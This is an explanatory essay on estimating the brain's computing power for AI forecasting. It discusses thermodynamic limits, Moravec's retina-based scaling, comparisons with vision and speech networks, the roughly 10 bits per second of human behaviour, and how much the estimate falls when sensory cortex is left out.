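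Carlsmith was more persuaded by how wasteful the brain's machinery is. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than 10 billion times the Landauer minimum. Jess Riedel adds in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Nearly reversible computing would require hardware that loses almost no energy. There is little sign that neurons are like that, although the reversible-computing researcher Michael Frank thought some processes in the brain might be. The physicist David Wolpert says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that statistical physicists today largely regard reversible computation as a non-starter.

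The same waste implies that the requirement is far below the ceiling. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Laughlin and colleagues (1998) that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times kT for each bit they handle. If the brain spent all its 20 watts at those rates, it could handle between 5e13 and 5e16 bits a second. At one FLOP per bit, that is within the range Carlsmith gets by counting synapses. The match is only suggestive, since he wasn't sure what Laughlin's group meant by observing a bit.

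According to notes by Open Philanthropy, Kaplan compared the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still found the method helpful for answering people who say that we have no idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would take a very detailed biophysical simulation.

This ceiling is consistent with the emulation figures, even though 1e25 FLOP/s is 10,000 times higher, because simulating a physical system can take far more arithmetic than the system could perform. For example, a glass of water at rest does no useful computation, but following its molecules would overwhelm any computer. If the two assumptions hold, nearly all the arithmetic at level 6 reproduces physical detail that the brain's performance doesn't depend on.

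### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell has argued that the brain wastes much less energy than these comparisons suggest. He was responding to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell thought the simple Landauer figure was the wrong standard because it ignores what real components have to do.

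He first argued that a switch running at the Landauer minimum is barely more reliable than a coin toss, and that a dependable one needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6e-19 joules), roughly 50 times the minimum. He then added the energy needed to move bits along wires. He assumed that the brain's fibres have a total length of a billion metres and carry an average of 10 bits a second, and that moving each bit a nanometre takes 1e-19 joules, which comes to about 1 watt.

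Finally, Cannell treated a synapse as an analog device that multiplies by letting a variable number of charged particles through. He calculated that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, or 1e-15 joules, per multiplication. At 1e14 to 1e15 operations a second, that adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain runs on 10 or 20 watts, so by this estimate its efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for a machine of its kind. Cannell concluded that by the time computers matched the brain, they would have used up most of their possible gains in efficiency, leaving little room for a sudden leap beyond it.

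*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes all three steps. A reliable memory cell needs a high energy barrier, but a well-designed device can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and has to lose only the Landauer minimum. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog. The minimum energy needed to erase the two 8-bit inputs of a digital multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's synapse. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

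Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they switch, and that almost nobody is working on reversible ones. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. With that qualification, his claim may be true of the machines people now know how to build, but it can't rule out better ones the way a law of physics could.

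Another objection is that the brain's energy efficiency matters less than Cannell supposed. A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* considered a computer that matched a person but used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. It would use about 20 kilowatts, which costs 2 dollars an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, much less than most people's wages in rich countries. The brain could also carry out its own operations very efficiently and still perform many that a better-designed program would not need.

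The dispute makes little difference to the estimated FLOP/s. Cannell puts the brain near its energy limit because he thinks each operation takes a lot of energy, not because he thinks the brain performs more operations. His count of 1e14 to 1e15 operations a second is in the middle of Carlsmith's range.

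## What follows if the eye is used as the yardstick for the whole brain?

To make a functional estimate of the brain's computation, a forecaster picks a region whose job computers can already do, works out how much computation the job takes, and scales the result up to the whole brain. This avoids having to decide which parts of a cell matter for thinking, as an estimate based on neurons and synapses requires. Moravec used the retina, which neuroscientists understood unusually well and which does some of the same work as his robot vision programs.

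### Moravec's estimate

The retina's last neurons, called ganglion cells, each send one fibre down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, took each fibre to report on one small patch of the image. It signals an edge, which is a difference in brightness between neighbouring points, or motion, which is a difference between one moment and the next. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect either in similar video. He assumed ten images a second, roughly the rate above which people can't pick out the separate images:

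1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 1e14 instructions per second

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each of 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons together without simulating any of them individually. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) treated the figure as a lower bound because nobody understood the cortex well enough to write such programs.

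Moravec checked his total against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at 1/30 efficiency, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched.

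This is weak support, because nobody has measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's true figure were 1e16, his efficiency would have to be 1/3,000, which is just as plausible for an organ that didn't evolve to play chess. Deep Blue's figure also depends on its method, since a program with a better way of selecting positions to examine could play as well with less computation.

His other check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate. Computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history, but he explained that customers preferred it because it lets a computer run through its whole memory in about a second. Video processors and security cameras have very different ratios, so the match is weak evidence for either of his figures for the brain.

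### How the forecast turned out

*Robot Predictions Evolution* describes how Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain changed. In the early 1970s he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and got about 1e12 operations a second. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale project could reach this in ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

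By the mid-1980s he had turned to the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain by number of neurons, which gave 1e13. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 1e14, which he expected from a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The date barely moved, even though he now expected ten times the computation at a tenth of the price, because newer data showed that computers were improving faster than he had thought. In 2009 he estimated that it would take another 20 or 30 years, which pushed the date to between 2029 and 2039.

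Moravec's 1998 forecast was about right on speed. The RTX 5090 graphics card of 2025 is rated at about 1e14 FLOP/s in general arithmetic, which matches his target if one FLOP counts as one instruction. The forecast was less accurate on price. Nvidia launched the card at $1,999, twice what he allowed for a whole computer, and shops have usually charged more. The card also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of the 100 terabytes he thought a mind would need.

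Hobbyists could afford something close to his target much earlier by buying several cards. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* takes the midpoint of his two later estimates, about 3e13 operations a second, and cites a 2007 prediction that a $1,000 machine would reach that speed around 2020. By 2009, a graphics card with about 2 TFLOPS cost roughly $500, so 16 of them would have reached it for about $8,000, though nobody knew how to program them to think like a person.

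### Volume, neurons or synapses?

The brain is 100,000 times larger than the retina only by some measures. The table applies several measures that Carlsmith collected to Moravec's estimate of 1e9 instructions a second for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | Instructions per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4e12 |
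| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 1e14 to 1e15 |

Estimates for the whole brain vary by a factor of 1,000 even when the estimate for the retina stays the same. Even the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's is uncertain, because people disagree about the size of the retina. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, or at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Sarpeshkar gave it an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, or 0.4 cubic centimetres.

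Neither area looks right. An eyeball is about 2.4 centimetres across, so its entire surface is only 18 square centimetres, and the retina lines somewhat more than half of the inside. If the retina's area is about 10 square centimetres, then with either man's figure for its thickness, the brain is 3,000 to 9,000 times larger than the retina. Moravec's method then gives 3e12 to 9e12 instructions a second, at most a tenth of the figure he published.

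Moravec preferred to scale by volume because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. He argued that evolution could build either two small neurons or one big one from the same materials and energy, so counting cells would be misleading. Scaling by volume therefore gives an estimate of 1,000 instructions a second for an average brain neuron and only 10 for an average retinal neuron. Sandberg objected that tissues with different structures can't be compared by volume, and preferred to count neurons. But counting neurons gives most of the weight to the cerebellum's tiny granule cells, the kind of distortion Moravec complained of.

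Synapses seem the best basis for scaling from the retina to the whole brain, since estimates built from the brain's parts assign most of the arithmetic to them. Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina has about a billion synapses, though Carlsmith couldn't tell where he got this number. With that count, Moravec's figure for the retina works out to about one instruction per synapse per second. At the same rate, the whole brain would need 1e14 to 1e15 instructions per second, which is in the middle of the range Carlsmith got from counting spikes.

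### What else the retina does

Moravec counted only edge and motion detection, but Carlsmith lists several other abilities that neuroscientists have found in the retina. It can respond ahead of a moving object's position, which makes up for the delay in its light-sensitive cells. When a regular series of flashes stops, it can signal that the next flash is missing. It also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and it helps suppress vision while the eye jumps between points.

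Some of these need little computation. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that a model with three variables could describe how it adapts to light. Moravec acknowledged in an earlier book that the rate of ten images a second may also be too low, because people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Using 50 images a second would multiply his estimate by five.

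Neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells need far more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained one on the responses of salamander cells to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the cells' responses, and the cells' own variability limits any model to about 0.8. Predicting one cell for one second takes 2e10 FLOP. Nearly all of that is spent on processing the images, so predicting more cells adds little computation.

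The compute per cell therefore depends on how many cells share the network. It is about 2e9 FLOP/s for the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells, which lowers it to 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. With only 5 to 15 cells sharing each network, the same retina would need 2e15 FLOP/s.

Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a different network on primate cells and accounted for about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. The network uses about 1e5 FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or about 1e8 FLOP/s. If each ganglion cell needs its own copy, the retina needs 1e14 FLOP/s, 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up the two networks by the factors in the table gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain.

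Carlsmith took these results as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 1e17 FLOP/s. The networks are incomplete, since they take in a black-and-white patch of at most 50 × 50 pixels and were trained on only a narrow range of scenes. But they may also be much larger than necessary. The salamander network needs 2e10 FLOP/s for its small patch, while a program that recognises a thousand kinds of object can process ten 224 × 224 colour pictures a second with 1e10 FLOP/s. The networks also have to predict every spike, which is a stricter requirement than doing the retina's job.

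### Is the retina like the rest of the brain?

The retina changes less with experience than the cortex does, and its neurons have fewer connections. Signals mostly travel through the retina in one direction, while in the cortex they often loop back. The retina also has to fit inside the eye, and it has to be transparent because light passes through its other neurons before reaching the cells that detect it.

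These differences don't clearly make the estimate too low. According to Carlsmith, Moravec replied that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average neural tissue, because vision matters so much for survival. If so, scaling up from the retina gives too high a figure. Meister saw nothing simplistic about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every chemical signal found elsewhere in the brain. The difference in learning is harder to dismiss, because much of what people can do depends on learning and Moravec's 100 instructions per detection don't include any for it.

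### Starting from the visual cortex

Starting from the cortex itself can avoid some of these problems. Image-recognition networks do part of the visual cortex's job, and some of their units respond to lines and curves much as its neurons do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a network trained to classify pictures to predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex (V1). Its predictions accounted for 51.6% of the variation that a model could explain, slightly more than those of a network trained directly on the neurons' activity.

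The resemblance covers only part of what V1 does. In just over half of the 307 neurons that Cadena's group recorded, the picture accounted for more than 15% of the variation in spiking, with an average of 28% among those neurons. The networks predicted about half of that picture-driven variation. Carlsmith multiplied the three figures (a half, 28% and a half) to estimate that such networks explain at least 7% of all the variation in V1. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's own movements and to where it believes it is in a maze.

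Carlsmith began with EfficientNet-B2, which uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture. The correct label is among its five guesses 95% of the time, about as often as for a person who tried the same test. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, and running the network at that rate takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. He then needed two more numbers, which he says he largely made up.

One is how much bigger the network would have to be to recognise things as well as a person. He tried factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. The factor of 10 allows for the finer detail that the eye sends to the brain, and the factor of 100 matches a larger network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs, though still imperfectly. The other number is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes into classifying images. He used 10% for his low estimate, 1% for the middle one and 1% of V1 alone for the high one. The whole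 visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the middle estimate is:

1e10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.01% to 0.1% of the brain) = 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s

His low and high estimates are 1e13 to 1e14 and 3e16 to 3e17. He worried that the share might not have a true value, and compared estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Still, getting well above 1e17 requires assuming that a network with human-level accuracy on a standard test does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of V1. He took this as weak evidence that his main range of 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low.

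*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a forum post, makes a much more generous assumption about the network. It equates CoAtNet-7, which uses 2.6e12 FLOP per picture, with the whole of V1, which has 0.3% of the brain's neurons. At ten pictures a second, that gives 8e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The author then concluded that the assumption had failed, because V1 handles far more detail than the network, combines views from successive eye movements and follows motion.

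CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Equating the smaller network with V1 would have given an answer of about 3e12. The choice of network therefore matters as much as V1's share of the brain, and engineers choose a network's size for their own reasons.

### Drexler and Cannell

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, made lower estimates in 2019, which Carlsmith lists but did not check. The speech-recognition network Deep Speech 2 needs about 1e9 FLOP/s to transcribe speech. Drexler assumed that the same task takes at least 0.1% of the brain's activity, which puts the brain at 1e12 FLOP/s or less. For machine translation he used 1e11 FLOP/s and 1% of the brain, which gives 1e13. He concluded that a 1 PFLOPS computer probably has at least ten times the brain's capacity.

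If the brain devotes more than 0.1% of its capacity to speech, Drexler's estimate for the whole brain falls further. So the main objection to his conclusion is that the network does only part of what the brain does with speech. Deep Speech 2 matched people on some recordings, but people can also follow one voice in a crowded room and understand what they hear. The 0.1% should include only the brain capacity used for what the network does, and nobody has measured that share.

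In 2022 Jacob Cannell compared the visual cortex with CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million images and their captions. He ranked CLIP's vision between an owl monkey's and a person's. He guessed that classifying images occupies about 10% of the neurons used for vision, and thought neural networks' other visual abilities were improving along with classification.

Cannell mainly compared the total computation used in learning, which he put at about 1e21 operations both for CLIP and for an owl monkey's visual cortex by the time the animal matures. But he got the monkey's figure by scaling down a synapse-based estimate for the human brain, so the match supports that estimate only if his ranking of CLIP is right.

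His figures can also give a rough estimate of the computation needed to run a brain. CLIP uses about 1e11 FLOP per image, or 1e12 FLOP/s at ten images a second. If that is a tenth of the work of a person's visual cortex, and the visual cortex is a tenth of the brain, the whole brain needs 1e14 FLOP/s. If CLIP instead does a tenth of the work of an owl monkey's visual cortex, the estimate for the human brain rises to 1e16 FLOP/s, because Cannell gave the monkey's brain 1% of the capacity of a human one.

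| Estimate | Task | FLOP/s for the task | Assumed share of the brain | FLOP/s, whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Transcribing speech | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Drexler | Translation | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |
| Carlsmith, low | Classifying images | 1e11 | 0.1% to 1% | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| From Cannell's figures | Classifying images | 1e12 | 0.01% to 1% | 1e14 to 1e16 |
| Carlsmith, middle | Classifying images | 1e12 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1e15 to 1e16 |
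| *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* | Classifying images | 2.6e13 | 0.3% | 8e15 |
| Carlsmith, high | Classifying images | 1e13 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3e16 to 3e17 |

### Newer vision networks

Vision networks have since come to do more of what the visual cortex does. Meta trained DINOv3, released in August 2025, on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. Programmers can use its output to classify a picture, outline the objects in it or estimate how far away they are. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released the same year, to predict the missing parts of more than a million hours of video. It therefore processes motion, which the older classifiers did not.

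The largest version of DINOv3 has about 7 billion parameters and divides a picture into patches 16 pixels wide. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each patch, a 256 × 256 pixel picture takes about 3.6e12 FLOP, and ten pictures a second take 3.6e13 FLOP/s. If this is 10% of the visual cortex's work, the share Carlsmith used in his low estimate, the brain needs about 4e15 to 4e16 FLOP/s. But he chose that share for a network that only classified images. If DINOv3 did everything the visual cortex does, which it doesn't, the estimate for the brain would be 4e14 to 4e15 FLOP/s.

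The leading commercial AI models of 2026 can answer questions about what is happening in a picture, which is closer to what people use their eyes for. Their developers don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for them. Choosing what share of the brain to compare them with would also be harder, because answering such questions takes language and general knowledge as well as vision.

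## How much does the figure fall if sensory processing is left out?

Estimates of the brain's computation normally cover everything the brain does, including seeing, hearing and controlling the muscles. A machine that only had to think, as a text-only AI model does, would presumably need less. One way to estimate how much less is to take a whole-brain figure, such as Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, and subtract the share used for the senses and movement.

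Leaving out sensory processing is attractive because the senses seem to deliver far more information than people use. Neuroscientists have estimated both amounts in bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### What the eyes deliver

Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the output of guinea pig retinas. They recorded the spikes of ganglion cells while showing the retinas videos of natural scenes, with the kinds of motion an animal sees when it moves its eyes or body. They repeated each video 60 to 100 times to separate firing that depended on the picture from random variation. On average, a ganglion cell conveyed between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on its type.

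A guinea pig's eye has about 100,000 ganglion cells, which together send roughly 875,000 bits a second. A human eye has about a million ganglion cells, so if each sends as much as a guinea pig cell, the eye sends about 1e7 bits a second.

So the human figure is extrapolated from another species. It also treats every cell as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene, so some of their information is redundant and the true total is lower. The rate per cell is well supported. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice, compared with 6.2 in retinas outside the body.

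*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives a much higher figure, 1e9 bits a second. Zheng and Meister calculated that one cone, a cell that detects light in daytime vision, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. But the rest of the retina compresses the cones' signals before anything reaches the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 1e8 bits a second, assuming that each of its million fibres carries 50 spikes a second and each spike carries 2 bits. Koch's cells averaged only 3 to 10 spikes a second. The awake mouse cells fired about 34 times a second, but each spike carried so little information that each cell transmitted about as much in total as one of Koch's.

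*The restless brain* gives even lower figures, with 1e6 bits a second leaving the retina and only 1e4 reaching the input layer of the primary visual cortex (V1). Zheng and Meister, however, say that the signals reach V1 with little loss. Estimates of how much visual information the cortex receives therefore differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

Even 1e7 bits a second from each eye is small compared with the traffic inside the brain. If 86 billion neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, and each spike carries 2 bits, they send each other about 2e10 to 2e11 bits a second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times what the two eyes deliver. Carlsmith mentions estimating the brain's computing capacity from its internal communication, but he had not vetted any such estimates.

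### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's other number is the rate at which people use information to choose what to do. They took tasks with a clear standard of success and asked how many different outcomes a person could choose between in a given time. A good typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. Each character carries only about 1 bit on average, because a reader of English can often guess the next letter, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

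The same method works for contests of memory and perception:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 1 bit per character | 0.1 seconds per character | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

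The 65 bits are enough to pick out one arrangement of the cube from all possible ones, and the 226 bits do the same for the cards.

Ten bits a second is a rough average of results that run from about 5 to 50. The rate is 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, and 30 to 50 over half a second for recognizing objects. It also depends on the units counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of 39 bits a second counting sounds and 13 counting words. These differences hardly matter next to the hundred-million-fold gap between the rates for the cones and for behaviour.

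People have objected that the fingers are too slow to keep up with the mind. Zheng and Meister reply that inspecting a Rubik's cube requires little movement and is still no faster than typing. Another objection is that a glance seems to take in a whole scene in rich detail. They regard this impression as an illusion, which arises because people can turn the sharp centre of their vision to any part of the scene whenever they want.

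Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the calculation omits the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, puts a number on posture alone. It considers 14 groups of joints with 10 possible positions each, updated 10 times a second:

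14 × log2(10) × 10 = about 465 bits per second

This figure overstates how much the brain decides because it treats all the positions as equally likely at every moment. A knee that was straight a tenth of a second ago is probably still straight. Sauerbrei's general point still seems right, since a correction to someone's balance can determine whether they fall. But he was talking about control of the body, which a machine that only thinks wouldn't need. For conscious tasks, he called the argument "pretty airtight".

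Some thoughts may also never show up in behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the 10 bits measure how quickly people make choices that affect a task, so a faster internal stream of plans and meanings could also exist. Jiang leaves the size of any such stream an open question.

Zheng and Meister also used their rate to estimate how much a person could learn in a lifetime. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, while the brain's synapses could store up to 50 terabytes. If they are right, Moravec's 100 terabytes of memory is far more than a mind needs to hold what it has learned, though the brain may store that information very inefficiently.

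That calculation assumes people learn little without noticing, and Zheng and Meister defend the assumption with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to the stripes, which reduced the range of angles they saw from 180 degrees to about 40. That change takes only about 2 bits to describe, but the kittens' brains had to process a great many images to learn it.

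### Why bits don't settle the amount of arithmetic

The amount of computation used per bit can vary enormously. A video recorder stores millions of bits a second with very little arithmetic for each. Deep Blue, which ran at the equivalent of 3e12 instructions a second, produced about 5 bits when it chose one of roughly 30 legal chess moves. If it took three minutes on a move, it used about 5e14 instructions, or 1e14 per bit. A brain that uses 1e15 FLOP/s to produce 10 bits a second also uses 1e14 operations per bit, though the match is a coincidence. A mathematician who works for a year to decide whether a conjecture is true produces one bit, so a small output doesn't mean the work was easy.

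The amount of computation that sensory processing needs is uncertain, even for the eye. Moravec's estimate of 1e9 instructions a second for the retina comes to about 100 instructions for each bit the retina sends. The neural networks that reproduce the retina's spikes use 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, or 1 million to 10 million FLOP per bit.

Zheng and Meister think that decisions should require few neurons. They cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how monkeys make decisions in perception experiments. They also point out that a fruit fly flies, navigates, fights and mates with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead important for planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains.

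If 86 billion neurons need 1e15 FLOP/s, the 2,000-neuron circuit would need about 2e7 FLOP/s at the same rate per neuron. That is presumably too little for a human mind, because the circuit makes one kind of choice and people make thousands. Meister acknowledged in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that there is no useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex needs a billion neurons.

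He suggested that they may be needed for switching. A driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer, and each time needs a different few bits from the scene and uses them differently. The circuits that reconfigure the brain several times a second could be large even though only 10 bits a second pass through them. If so, thinking takes far more computation than the low rate of behaviour suggests.

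Zheng and Meister's comparison of a neuron with a whole person is also less striking than it sounds. They say that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as all of a person's behaviour, because it fires a few times a second. They cite Lennie for the firing rate, but he estimated 0.16 spikes a second for the human cortex. At 2 bits per spike, a neuron firing at that rate would transmit about a third of a bit a second.

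### The subtraction

We can't work out from data rates how much computation to remove, but we can count the neurons in the parts of the brain we want to leave out. Zheng and Meister divide the brain into an "outer" part, which handles the rapid flow of sensations and commands to the muscles, and an "inner" part, which makes decisions using the small amount of sensory information that reaches it. We are trying to subtract the outer part and keep only the inner part.

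The cortex has about 16 billion neurons. V1 has about a billion of them, arranged in some 10,000 modules of 100,000 neurons, each of which analyses a small patch of the scene. The figure for V1's neurons in the forum post that compared it with an image-recognition network was only about a quarter as large. The other three primary areas are the two that first receive signals for hearing and touch, and the one that sends commands to the muscles. If each of these also had a billion neurons, which is probably generous, the four primary areas would have a quarter of the cortex's neurons.

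Later stages of vision, such as recognizing faces and following motion, take up much more of the cortex. Carlsmith estimates that the whole visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, or 0.9 to 8.6 billion. The top of that range is more than half of the cortex's neurons, and the bottom is less than Zheng and Meister's count for V1 alone. Brain-imaging maps usually give vision between a fifth and a third of the cortical surface, depending on how they count areas that respond to sight but also to sound, touch or attention. The cortex outside the sensory and motor areas is called association cortex. It combines information from different senses and contributes to language, memory and planning.

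For the prefrontal cortex, Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No Relative Expansion of the Number of Prefrontal Neurons in Primate and Human Evolution*, used the method of dissolving tissue and counting the nuclei. They found that it has about 8% of the cortex's neurons, or 1.3 billion. Applying that share to the whole-brain figure gives:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1.3 billion ÷ 86 billion = 1.5e13 FLOP/s

Counting only the prefrontal cortex and scaling by neurons reduces the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s by a factor of 66. But a factor of five of that reduction comes from excluding brain regions outside the cortex, mainly the cerebellum. If we scale by synapses instead, the cortex keeps nearly all of the 1e15 FLOP/s, and the prefrontal cortex gets 8% of that, or 8e13 FLOP/s.

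The table gives both versions. The last column assumes that neurons throughout the cortex have the same average number of synapses.

| Part kept | Neurons | FLOP/s, scaled by neurons | FLOP/s, scaled by synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| Whole cortex | 16 billion | 1.9e14 | about 1e15 |
| Cortex without the primary areas | 12 billion | 1.4e14 | 7.5e14 |
| Cortex without the primary areas or any visual cortex, at its largest | 4.4 billion | 5e13 | 2.8e14 |
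| Prefrontal cortex alone | 1.3 billion | 1.5e13 | 8e13 |

As with the retina, synapses are a better basis for scaling than neurons. Scaling by synapses, removing the primary areas reduces the computation needed by a quarter. If computing power doubled every year, that would bring the forecast date forward by about five months. Keeping only the prefrontal cortex would bring it forward by three and a half years, or six years when scaling by neurons.

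However, a prefrontal cortex alone could not think like a person. Much of the tissue people use to understand sentences is in the temporal lobe, and forming new memories of events depends on the hippocampus, both of which are outside the prefrontal cortex. The figures of 1.5e13 and 8e13 therefore cover only part of the system that does the thinking, and they are too low for the whole system if its other parts need computation at the same rate.

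There is also no clear point where sensory processing ends. Zheng and Meister expect the brain to reduce sensory information gradually, over many steps. A line between sensing and deciding would have to run through the middle of the superior colliculus, a structure that receives signals directly from the retina. Its upper layers respond to small patches of the scene much as the retina does, while its lower layers signal where the animal is about to move its eyes or head.

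Even in V1, most synapses would keep working without input from the eyes. According to *The restless brain*, fewer than 10% of the synapses in V1's input layer carry incoming visual information. The rest carry signals from elsewhere in the brain, which could help interpret the picture or predict what comes next.

### People who cannot see

People born blind seem to do better than sighted people on some tests of memory and hearing, but there is no good evidence that they are more intelligent in general. If intelligence simply depended on how much cortex was free from sensory work such as vision, the difference ought to be large.

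One explanation is that a brain can't reorganize itself completely within a lifetime. Genes lay down many of the visual cortex's connections before birth, in a pattern suited to vision. A species that evolved without sight but kept a human-sized brain might use the same tissue much more effectively. It would be a fairer test of the argument, but no such species exists.

Another explanation is that most of the work is in modelling the world and reasoning about it, rather than in handling sensory data. A blind person still has to find the way across a city, remember where the cups are and predict what other people will do. This takes much the same model of the world, and building it from less information may be just as hard or harder. On this view, brains are large because these problems are difficult, and a machine that received only text would still need a lot of computation to reason about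 the world the text describes.

The second explanation is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows how to measure the computational difficulty of an animal's life. Studying animals with large eyes and small brains might help. If they see well, handling a lot of visual data doesn't by itself require a large brain.

Brain scans show that people born blind use their visual cortex for other tasks. *Early 'Visual' Cortex Activation Correlates with Superior Verbal Memory Performance in the Blind* (Amedi et al., 2003) reports scans of ten people blind from birth. Their visual cortex, including V1, became active when they recalled words, even with nothing to hear or touch. The blind participants also remembered words better than sighted people did, and those with stronger V1 activity tended to have better verbal memory.

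Activity on a scan doesn't prove that the tissue contributes to the task. Amedi and colleagues tested this in a further experiment in 2004, using magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the back of the brain while people thought of a verb to go with a noun. Blind participants made more mistakes, often choosing a verb with the wrong meaning, while sighted participants were unaffected. Bedny and colleagues (2011), in *Language Processing in the Occipital Cortex of Congenitally Blind Adults*, found that parts of the visual cortex responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, as ordinary language areas do.

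These results count against treating the visual cortex as special-purpose machinery, since the same tissue can process images or words depending on the input it receives during development. But they also give some support to subtracting the visual cortex from the figure for sighted people. The sighted participants did the verbal tasks without noticeable help from V1, so a machine that matched them on those tasks wouldn't need to copy what V1 was doing.

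### People with much of the brain missing

Some people live fairly ordinary lives with much less brain than usual. *Brain of a White-Collar Worker* (Feuillet et al., 2007) describes a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital because of weakness in one leg. Scans showed that fluid had filled most of his skull and pressed his brain into a thin layer around the fluid. His IQ was 75, which is low but was evidently enough for his job.

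The case is weaker evidence than it appears from the pictures. The fluid had built up slowly since childhood, and slow pressure can squeeze and stretch tissue without killing a corresponding share of the neurons. Nobody counted the neurons he had left, so we can't say how far his brain's computing capacity had fallen.

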